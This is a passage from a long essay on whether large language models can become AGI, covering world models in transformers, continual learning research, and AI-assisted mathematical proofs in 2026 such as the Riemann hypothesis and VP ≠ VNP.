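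*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) changes what this result means. The researchers looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy, and for 89% of the moves they tested, they could work out which intersection came next. When they changed the model's internal position to another intersection next to the destination, it usually chose the correct turn from there.

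Beckmann and colleagues trace the mistakes to the model losing track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for its current position is weak, it can mistake one intersection for another. This happens mostly late in long routes when the destination is still far away, a situation that made up only 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

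The models trained on shortest routes do have poor maps. The table's first column of results shows Vafa and colleagues' score for accepting the same continuations. The second shows the share of routes that stayed valid when Vafa's team replaced half the turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The third shows the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify inside the network.

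| Training routes | Same continuations | Valid with detours | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 93% | 99.6% |

The same training method therefore produced a good or bad map depending on the data. Results for Othello were similar. When Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li and colleagues' models, the one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship data set was also much smaller, which may partly explain the difference.

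Human writing probably resembles the shortest routes more than the random walks, because people mostly describe sensible actions and leave out what happens after odd ones. This gives some support to LeCun's complaint about text. Training with rewards may help, since the model makes its own attempts and can learn from the results of bad ones.

His idea about what to predict also has some support. Beckmann and colleagues tested a transformer that had learned to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, an approach similar to JEPA. They could identify the next intersection for 95% of moves, compared with 82% for a model of the same size that had learned only to predict tokens. However, the transformer trained on both tasks was only slightly better at finding its way.

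A model can also predict a system well without learning the laws behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. After further training to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of data, and looks for the cause in the model's built-in preferences. An ordinary LLM can state Newton's law correctly, but only because people discovered it and wrote it down.

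### Robots and self-driving cars

Transformers already control robots. Gamble describes the dominant approach as vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements directly. An early example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, started from a model trained on text and images from the web. Its developers divided each kind of movement into 256 steps and represented the steps as tokens, so the model could learn to move an arm the same way it had learned to write. Continuous movement therefore doesn't rule out token prediction.

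According to Gamble, these models have two main weaknesses. The best training data come from people steering robots by remote control, so a company can collect only as much as its robots and operators have time for. What a model learns on one robot also often transfers poorly to a robot with a different body.

Companies are trying to get around both problems with recordings of people. Generalist has trained on about 500,000 hours of everyday tasks, recorded by wearable devices. That is about 30 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. 1X trains a model to predict video, first on internet footage and then on footage from a human point of view. A second model turns the predicted video into movements for a humanoid robot. Even so, LeCun complained in his debate with the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown that no robot can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. The head of Odyssey, a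 start-up that builds world models, told Transformer that today's general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

Driving has gone further, and Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in certain areas. Tesla is building one model for cars and humanoid robots, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies LeCun's architecture to driving. LeCun is right that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and that people learn to drive with far less practice. But Waymo's system is not an LLM, so models that learn from text are not the only ones that need so much experience.

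AGI, as defined here, does not require a body. A robot's inability to fill a dishwasher counts against LLMs only if the same gap in understanding also causes mistakes in desk work, such as checking whether a mechanic could reach every bolt in a new engine.

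## Can a model with fixed weights keep learning?

People get better at a job for years, because what they learn stays with them and helps them learn more. Researchers call this continual learning. An AGI would need it too, and developers who want it from an LLM have three options:

- They can give the model a longer context window and let it keep notes. It then relies on in-context learning, which means using new information in the window without any change to the weights.
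- They can keep changing the weights while people use the model.
- They can retrain the model often and replace the old version each time.

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that context and notes cannot take the place of changes to the weights.

### Imitating a learner

Byrnes's main example of real learning is a deep Q network, a type of system that learned to play Atari games in 2013. It starts with random weights and predicts how many points each move will eventually bring. An update rule then uses the results to change the weights and improve the predictions. Given enough moves, the network finds strategies that nobody showed it. Byrnes thinks the brain learns in a broadly similar way, so someone who spends 20 years in a career gains new ways of thinking as well as new facts.

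Suppose a transformer learns to predict this network's moves in the game Breakout, from its first random attempts up to its millionth step. Developers then fix the transformer's weights and let it play by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. It may play about as well as the network did. But Byrnes expects that playing another ten million moves would not make it far better than anything it had seen in training, even with every move in its context window. To improve that much, it would have to do with fixed weights what the network did by changing its weights millions of times.

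An ideal imitator could search through all possible programs, find the network's learning algorithm and run it. Training a transformer searches only among settings of its weights. Byrnes doubts that training could find weights that implement a quite different learning algorithm and run it for millions of steps. He says the only practical way to find out what such an algorithm does after that many steps is to run it, and a system that does so is no longer imitating.

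The universality theorems rule out a stronger version of this claim. With enough intermediate tokens, a transformer could in principle work through the network's entire training step by step, but it would need an absurd number of them. A 2015 version of the Atari network needs roughly a billion multiplications for each update. At one multiplication per token, a million updates would take 10^15 tokens, over 30 times as much text as Microsoft used to train its model. An LLM agent could instead write a program that trains such a network. Byrnes would count that as real learning, but the new skill would be in the other network. He expects that somebody will eventually build continual learning this way, with code that changes the weights.

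He warns readers not to conclude that LLMs are unintelligent or that they could never scale to superintelligence. He also takes no position in the post on how far current models still depend on imitation. In the discussion below the post, however, he made the broader claim that no kind of training, including RLVR, could give a fixed network this ability, and he offered less support for it.

Some researchers have trained transformers on records of other systems learning by trial and error, hoping the transformers would pick up the learning algorithm. Byrnes objects that none of the experiments he has read shows a transformer going beyond what it saw its teacher achieve. Learning faster than the teacher is weak evidence, because someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent may need only two without having learned how to work out a strategy. Byrnes suggests a better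 test: end the training record well before the teacher reaches its best play and see whether the transformer keeps improving.

One reader reported that a small recurrent network trained on 50 steps of a simple rule for choosing between slot machines kept learning correctly until step 100. That rule needs only a count and an average for each machine, so the result is weak evidence that such a network could imitate millions of changing weights.

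### A textbook on an unknown subject

Byrnes also proposed a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from an LLM's training data. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it to solve hard problems that the books do not answer directly. He predicts that it would fail.

The concepts in linear algebra depend on each other. An eigenvector makes no sense to someone who doesn't know what a matrix does, and most sentences in the textbook connect one unfamiliar concept with another. A student would spend weeks on the early chapters until the terms became familiar, and her brain would change as she learned. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to work out the concepts again in each forward pass, with only a fixed number of layers.

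A reader replied that the model could get past this limit by writing. Within a single pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. If the model needs 60 layers to work out what an eigenvector is, the first 60 layers at later positions cannot use the result. But if the model writes an explanation, later passes can use it from the first layer on. With *L* layers and *T* tokens, the longest chain of steps therefore grows from about *L* to about *T* × *L*. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens could take up to a million sequential steps. However, a token chosen from 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

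Byrnes answered that the explanation is just more text in the context window, and that the textbooks already contain good explanations. The model still has to understand the text well enough in one forward pass to write a useful next token. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors that quickly to a model that was never trained on linear algebra.

Both agree that writing lets a model take more steps. They disagree about whether any text could enable a model to take in a new concept in one pass. The reader conceded that current models are bad at this, but suggested that training with rewards could teach them to write explanations they can use, notice when an explanation isn't working and try another. Such learning might be slow and messy, as the human development of linear algebra was.

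The answer probably depends on how far a concept is from what the model already knows. For example, an explanation of eigenvectors might say, "Multiplying by a matrix turns and stretches arrows, and an eigenvector is an arrow that it doesn't turn." This relies on turning, stretching and arrows, which the model would know from other text. The explanation leaves out a lot, but the model could plausibly use it in a single pass. Other concepts may have no explanation in such familiar terms, and a model that doesn't yet understand a concept may not be able to find the explanation that would help. Byrnes hasn't ruled out that suitable explanations exist, but his critics haven't shown that models can write them.

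GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against Byrnes's view. Astra could evidently learn new rules and later use its own description of them when a program preserved its reasoning and its record of what it had explored. But the rules of a small game are much shallower than a branch of mathematics. Models trained only on old text would allow a more direct test.

### Longer context and notes

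A model learning in context can forget an earlier task even when everything fits in the window. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) trained networks to read labelled pictures from one task, then from another, and label new pictures from both. When the training rewarded only learning each task as it came up, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20% after the second, which is no better than guessing among five labels. The networks forgot more of the old tasks as they got better at learning new ones.

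The problem largely went away when they also trained the network to do well on the first task after reading the second. They then tested the method on handwritten digits, which the network had to learn two at a time, with the aim of telling all ten apart. After some further training on series of five tasks, it scored 84.3%. The best of the other methods they tested scored 79.0%, and ordinary gradient descent scored 19.5%. None of these methods stored old examples. A network that sees all the digits together gets nearly 100%.

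So gradient descent can produce a network that contains its own learning algorithm, one that works better for this purpose than several designed by people. But the experiments covered only sorting pictures into a few classes. On a simplified series of five photo tasks, the method scored 68.3%, while leading methods scored over 80% on the full version. Irie and colleagues also found that the network gradually lost old skills as the series got longer. Their results are far from the open-ended learning that Byrnes has in mind.

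Their network contains a matrix that it rewrites after each example, following a rule it learned in training. Only the matrix's starting values stay fixed. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid update their memory in a similar way. Whether such a network learns in its context or in its weights is partly a question of terminology.

Deployed models rely mainly on long context windows and stored notes. By early 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and chatbots can look up saved information about a user in a separate database. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much leading models improve with experience when they have these aids. The test covers six fields, including software engineering, database queries and disease forecasting. In each field, a series of tasks shares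 a hidden structure that a system can discover only if it remembers earlier tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026).

Asawa and colleagues measured how much each system gained from experience, separately from its initial ability. The agents often drew too much from what they had just seen, or failed to use what they had learned on earlier tasks. Dedicated memory systems did not help, and keeping earlier work in the context window worked better. This suggests that storage is no longer the main difficulty. An agent also has to judge which lessons will apply again, and the memory systems may have discarded details that turned out to matter.

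### Forgetting

Updating the weights while the model is in use would avoid Byrnes's objection, but training a network on something new tends to erase what it learned before. A network with two weights shows why. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with both weights starting at 0. For the first task, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and gradient descent raises both weights to 1. For the second, the input (1, 0) should give 0, so gradient descent lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ at 1. The network now gets the first task wrong, because (1, 1) gives 1 instead of 2.

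The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would have found them. A network can therefore forget a task even when it is large enough to learn both. Irie and colleagues make the same point about real networks, which typically do well on tasks learned together even when they forget one after learning the other. Researchers call this kind of sudden loss catastrophic forgetting.

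The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Another is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains a small addition to them:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. At rank 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain only 64,000 weights. Developers can remove this addition, called an adapter, to get the original model back. Adapters work well for small changes, but Transformer compares using them for large changes to using sticky notes to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

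### Turning documents into weights

Training an adapter for every new document would be slow. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, a February paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a second network to produce the adapter directly:

1. The LLM reads the document, and the second network receives the numbers that the LLM's layers compute.
2. In a single pass, the second network writes an adapter for the LLM.
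3. The LLM, now with the adapter, answers questions without the document in its context window.

The second network learned to make the LLM's answers match those the LLM gives when it can see the document. It could then handle a new document in less than a second, whereas training an adapter with gradient descent took 40 seconds or more per document.

On a reading test, a base model of about 2 billion weights using the method got 82.5% of the score it got when it could see the passage. The method also worked on documents longer than the model's 8,000-token window. With adapters, the model almost always found a number hidden in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens.

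These results are impressive for such a quick update, but they don't amount to continual learning. The training teaches the LLM to behave as though the document were in its context window. If Byrnes is right that a model cannot understand a linear algebra textbook in its window, then teaching it to behave as though the textbook were there won't make it understand the textbook either. Other training goals might avoid this problem.

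The adapter also grows with what it stores. Charakorn and colleagues add 8 to its rank for every 8,000 tokens, so ten million tokens would require a rank of 10,000, several times the maximum possible for the weight matrices of such a small model. An agent that learned from years of work would need to combine and compress its adapters without losing much information. Researchers had begun to work on this by November 2026, when *Latent Merger* proposed a way to merge adapters made from separate documents while limiting the rank of the result.

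Researchers have also applied the idea to much larger models. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) produced adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. When given the correct text so far, the adapted model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without the adapter. This shows that the adapter stores much of the document, but not that the model can reason with it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tested a similar system on questions about documents. The system did much better than a model without the document, but worse than one with the full text in its context window.

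Google has tried building the updates into the network itself. In its Titans design, as described by the publication Transformer, a small memory network changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. In a later design, Nested Learning, some weights change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, Google's experimental model with this design, had at most 1.3 billion weights. It did better than ordinary transformers on several tests, but these did not show whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that such models were probably just forgetting "a little bit less".

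Changing a deployed model's weights also has drawbacks, even if the method works. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main one is "loss of certification". Safety reviews, test scores and integration tests all apply to one set of weights, and they may no longer hold once the weights change. A model that learned from every user could also learn from those who wanted to make it behave badly.

### Networks that stop learning

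Preventing forgetting might not be enough to let a network learn indefinitely. After long training, a network can become worse at learning anything new, even if it remembers its old tasks perfectly. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

The Atari-playing systems that Byrnes uses as his model of real learning have this problem too. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that when the game changes repeatedly, these systems gradually lose the ability to learn the next one. Fewer units remain active, and the gradients shrink. An activation function that keeps each unit's negative values as well as its positive ones helped considerably. Changing the weights is therefore not enough for open-ended learning either.

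In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then started again with fresh English text. After each cycle, they trained a throwaway copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell.

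At first, knowing more languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, starting with the smallest. The slowdown was gradual. A model with 27 million weights had trained on 320 billion tokens by the time it was again learning Vietnamese as slowly as it had after the first cycle. The three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

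They fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token blocks, *T*, after which a model with *P* weights begins to lose plasticity:

*T* = 1.3 × 10^−5 × *P*^0.8269

For a model with a billion weights, this gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that these figures fit another group's experiments, in which models with a billion weights became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens, but models with 7 billion showed no consistent effect after 2 trillion.

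They conclude that scale alone cannot prevent the loss, because making a model ten times larger delays it only by a factor of about 6.7. But a delay may be enough in practice. For a model with a trillion weights, the formula puts the loss at over 500 trillion tokens, far more than the published training sets contain. This estimate is rough, because it applies the formula to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any they tested. A system that kept learning for decades might still reach the limit, unless its developers occasionally started again with a new network.

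The cause of plasticity loss remains unclear. In one model, over 95% of the units in a single layer had become almost inactive. But in a smaller model, plasticity kept getting worse after the share of inactive units had stopped rising.

Sutton and Javed want to solve both problems by changing the learning algorithm. Sutton helped develop continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces units that contribute little with new random ones, so that the network always has some units that can learn easily. He and Javed have also worked on methods that give each weight its own learning rate. A weight's rate rises when its corrections keep pointing in the same direction and falls when they cancel out. A weight that holds settled knowledge would then change very little when the network learns something else. This could plausibly cure both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but most of the evidence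 comes from networks far smaller than an LLM.

### Frequent retraining

Developers already teach LLMs new things by releasing new versions. They can make a new version by continuing to train an existing model on new material with some of the old text mixed in, so Transformer overstates the requirement when it says they have to retrain on everything the model already learned. They can also test the new weights before anyone uses them. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights does not apply to a series of models, because the weights change from one version to the next. Later versions can also learn from earlier mistakes if developers turn users' complaints into new training examples.

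Retraining is the only one of the three options that developers already use to teach models large amounts of new material permanently. But the model learns nothing lasting between versions, and a general model usually cannot include what one company knows about its own customers and software. People also decide much of what the next version should learn. Liu told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

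A reader of Byrnes's post suggested combining retraining with long context. A window of ten million tokens could hold about as much as an active speaker, such as a teacher, says in a year. At that rate, a window of two million tokens would last a little over two months. The model could learn a job from its window for a few months, and the next training run could then put the successful work into its weights. This would still require agents to learn well from what is in the window, and Asawa and colleagues found that they often do not.

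### The predictions of 2025

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years, according to Transformer. In August Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was not as difficult as it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

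Published results from 2026 do not support Douglas. Besides the failures on Continual Learning Bench, *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* found systematic failures both in systems that look up new information and in systems that train on it. The paper introduced ImprintBench, a test built from news events, changes to open-source software and records of users' changing preferences. Its tasks go beyond repeating a new fact and include replacing an outdated belief, combining new facts with old knowledge and recognising what the system doesn't know. The system must also bring up a fact without being asked for it directly, as a good assistant would remember a client's nut allergy when choosing a restaurant.

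GPT-6 Astra lost the notation it had invented when a task ended. A person who forgot their work that way would have to start every job as a beginner. Someone who cares mainly about long tasks might still be satisfied with an agent that can work for days.

Patel's forecast covers several years, so it is too early to call it correct, but little had happened by December 2026 to contradict it. Amodei's remark gave no date or test, and the rapid progress on adapters is at least compatible with it. Patel may also have been right about the difficulty but overestimated how much it would hold models back. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter that continued scaling, without a special method, would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. That had not happened either, but models had since become much better at mathematics and programming with weights that stayed fixed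 during use.

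## Can models go beyond the ideas in their training data?

In early 2025 the researcher Cole Wyeth asked whether LLMs had produced any novel insight. Sceptics thought it significant that nobody could point to an important discovery by an LLM, even though the models had been trained on more text than any person could read in many lifetimes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark made of unsolved problems, reports that by July 2026 AI systems had made "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics", such as one on the unit distance problem in geometry. Many more contributions followed in the autumn. Whether they count as novel insight depends on the kind of novelty one means.

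A result can be new even if the method is old. For example, someone might use a textbook algorithm to factor a large number that nobody has factored before. A combination can be new even if its parts are familiar, as when a mathematician uses a technique from one field to solve a problem in another. A concept is new when it gives people a way of thinking they did not have before. Évariste Galois introduced groups around 1830 to study which equations a formula can solve, and mathematicians now use them in almost every area of mathematics.

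New concepts are hard to tell apart from new combinations, because mathematicians define every concept in terms of earlier ones. The difficulty often lies in choosing the definition. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem from his own work that takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. Getting them right means going through a dozen or so classical papers and replacing their axioms with slightly more general ones. This isn't difficult to carry out, but somebody had to see which axioms to use. A useful test of a new concept is therefore whether it makes other things easier, which usually takes time to find out.

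### Hundreds of open problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a clever search alone can sometimes find. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.

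People chose the problems and wrote the prompts. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the others contained. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.

Later in October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

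The division of labour between model and researchers is clearest in a November paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. The paper concerns minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a method of finding one whose running time was very nearly proportional to the size of the network. They had spent decades looking for a method that was exactly proportional without using random choices, and the new paper gives one. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as writing that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with minimal human intellectual intervention. The model was GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers checked its argument, then simplified and clarified it.

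djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone, and others from people who relied heavily on it. The ranking measures how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which is only loosely related to how hard it is or what kind of idea it needs. Still, it makes one explanation unlikely, that the models had merely cleared up questions nobody had bothered with.

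Models have found new results, so that part of Wyeth's question has a clear answer. A critic can still argue that they did so by recombining existing human ideas.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and announced on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* above 1 were prime purely by chance, with probability 1/ln *x*, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million, on average. The true number is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The hypothesis says that for primes up to *n*, this difference never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

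Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, works in outline as follows. To show that some set has few points, construct a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero *m* times over at each of them, as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If there are *N* points, then *mN* ≤ *D*, so

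*N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

The bound improves as the polynomial's zeros are repeated more times. But a repeated zero is one where the derivative is also zero, and whole numbers have no derivative, so it was unclear how to make the argument work for ordinary primes.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a much simpler setting, and he guided the work to a situation that resembled that setting. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument uses theta lifts, a known construction that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a million when *X* = 10¹². Alpöge thought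 this alone would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

The work took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline begins with a determinant in the results that OpenAI published on 6 October, so a person took an idea from one company's model and developed it with another's. Working alone, Claude had earlier failed when Anthropic asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis, though it did find a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about.

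The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files passed every check, including one by a second, independently written program. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version that also passed, at about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

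### Marcus and Aaronson on what it means

Gary Marcus, a critic who wants to combine neural networks with symbols and rules, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but he argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that people have misread it. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have solved the problem alone, because the solution needed months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He had heard of no new technique or concept in the proof. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people wrote over many years, and medicine and business have no comparable resource. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

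The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a different view on the day of the announcement, in a post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was mocking the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots", which dismisses language models as machines for repeating text. He bet that the proof would stand, noting that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate. But he thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the proof's ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

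Aaronson expects the 372 October results to contain "clever new ideas" that people could use for all sorts of new things once they understood them (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). Marcus says only that he has not heard of any such ideas in the Riemann proof. The two statements are compatible, because two days after the announcement hardly anyone could have read enough of the proof to know whether it contained any.

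Marcus is right that Alpöge mattered, and that a system that still needs such a guide is not an AGI. But expert guidance works less well as a general explanation of where the ideas came from. No expert spent months guiding the model through each of the problems in the October release, and Khanna and his colleagues credit the model with the main ideas of their paper. Alpöge says that even in the Riemann proof, the most surprising step came from Claude. He was more like a supervisor who can tell that an approach is promising but would not have completed it himself.

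The comparison with Deep Blue is also misleading. Deep Blue could examine a very large number of positions because a chess program can generate and judge legal moves quickly. If each step of a proof offered only ten choices, a proof of 100 steps would be one path among 10^100. A model limited to 20 million tokens can make only 1,000 attempts if each takes 20,000 tokens. It would almost never succeed unless it were good at choosing which paths to try. The proof's original length isn't good evidence of brute force either, since most of it turned out to be unnecessary.

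The point about Lean is stronger, because an automated checker lets a model repeatedly discard its mistakes and try again, and few other kinds of work have one. But Lean doesn't explain everything either, since only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and a checker can't suggest the ideas it confirms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, agrees with Marcus that success depends on being able to test the answer, but disagrees about how much of the world that covers. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he points out includes making better AI.

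### Do the proofs contain new concepts?

The best evidence for new combinations comes from the mathematicians whose work the models used. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the days after the October release. Roman Sauer described a trick of his that replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with a more flexible object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He had used it several times in unexpected places, but had not thought of applying it to two problems that he considered "could not be farther apart". He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to both problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

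*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao as being "pretty sure" in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. He later speculated, before the proof appeared, that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. That date was far too late, but he may have been right about what the proof needed, because a new connection would meet his condition.

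In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges. He sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. For each proof, he measured the share of links between steps that join two different fields, and the effective number of fields, which is *N* if the steps are spread evenly over *N* fields and less if they are spread unevenly. The Riemann proof ranked first on both measures, with an effective 12 fields and 29% of links joining different fields. The other four were OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three proofs by people, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

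This fits what mathematicians had told Zador, that AI proofs draw on more areas than human ones. But it is weak evidence, because there were only five proofs and a program assigned their steps to fields partly from the file names. The Riemann proof was also very long, and a longer proof can draw on more fields simply because of its length. It would be worth repeating the measurement on the 76,000-line version.

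Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, writes that experts have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in the proof. Williams is more cautious and says the proof is too long, broad and rough to tell whether it contains new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. Rubinstein's guide to the proof is far from finished. Its second version, at 265 pages, reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but did not prove any of them outright. The Lean code establishes that the theorem is true, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why" (McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*).

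It is easier to judge whether the proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP goes beyond the ideas in the training data. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*, and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the determinant adds some products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. This small change seems to make the permanent much harder to compute. A computer can compute the determinant of an *n* × *n* table in about *n*³ operations, which is 125,000 for *n* = 50. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^*n*, or 10^15 for the same table. The conjecture is that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of operations polynomial in *n*.

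Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November. Anthropic's shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

e^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c*. A polynomial such as *n*^*k* equals e^(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes any fixed multiple of log *n*, so no polynomial is enough. From what he understood a day later, Aaronson described both proofs as an elaborate way of compressing the problem followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in 1891 to show that no list can include every infinite sequence of digits: take a sequence that differs from the first one on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

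People had expected the problem to require much more. Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory, a large research programme, applied advanced algebra and geometry to a closely related question, but the new proofs do not use it. Mathematicians had developed new concepts for a problem that was solved by applying an old concept in an ingenious new setting. If the models are weak at inventing concepts, this weakness may hold them back less often than people assumed.

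One of the October proofs, that of the Unique Games Conjecture, may well contain a new concept. The conjecture is, roughly, that for a range of optimisation problems it is infeasible to find approximate solutions better than those of one standard method. Researchers working on such questions use codes that spread a message over many symbols, so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few of them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's on the night it came out. In messages that Aaronson quotes in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she called it "alien craziness" and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", which has a recursive construction and is neither of the well-known ones.

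Her remarks are first impressions of a paper she found horribly written, and she thought a proof with a more natural code might exist. But she knows the existing codes well and did not recognise this one. Bessis's example suggests that the code will count as an important concept if researchers find other uses for it. Even if they don't, it seems unlikely that the code was in the model's training data.

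Mathematicians have already taken some of the work further. In the October release, a model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts he had considered "complete science fiction". Two weeks later, Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had worked through the proof, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

### Models that have read only old text

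It is hard to show that an idea is new to a model trained on most of the web, because some forgotten paper might contain it. Several people have therefore trained models only on old text. If a model trained only on text from before 1900 produced relativity, the idea could not have come from its training data.

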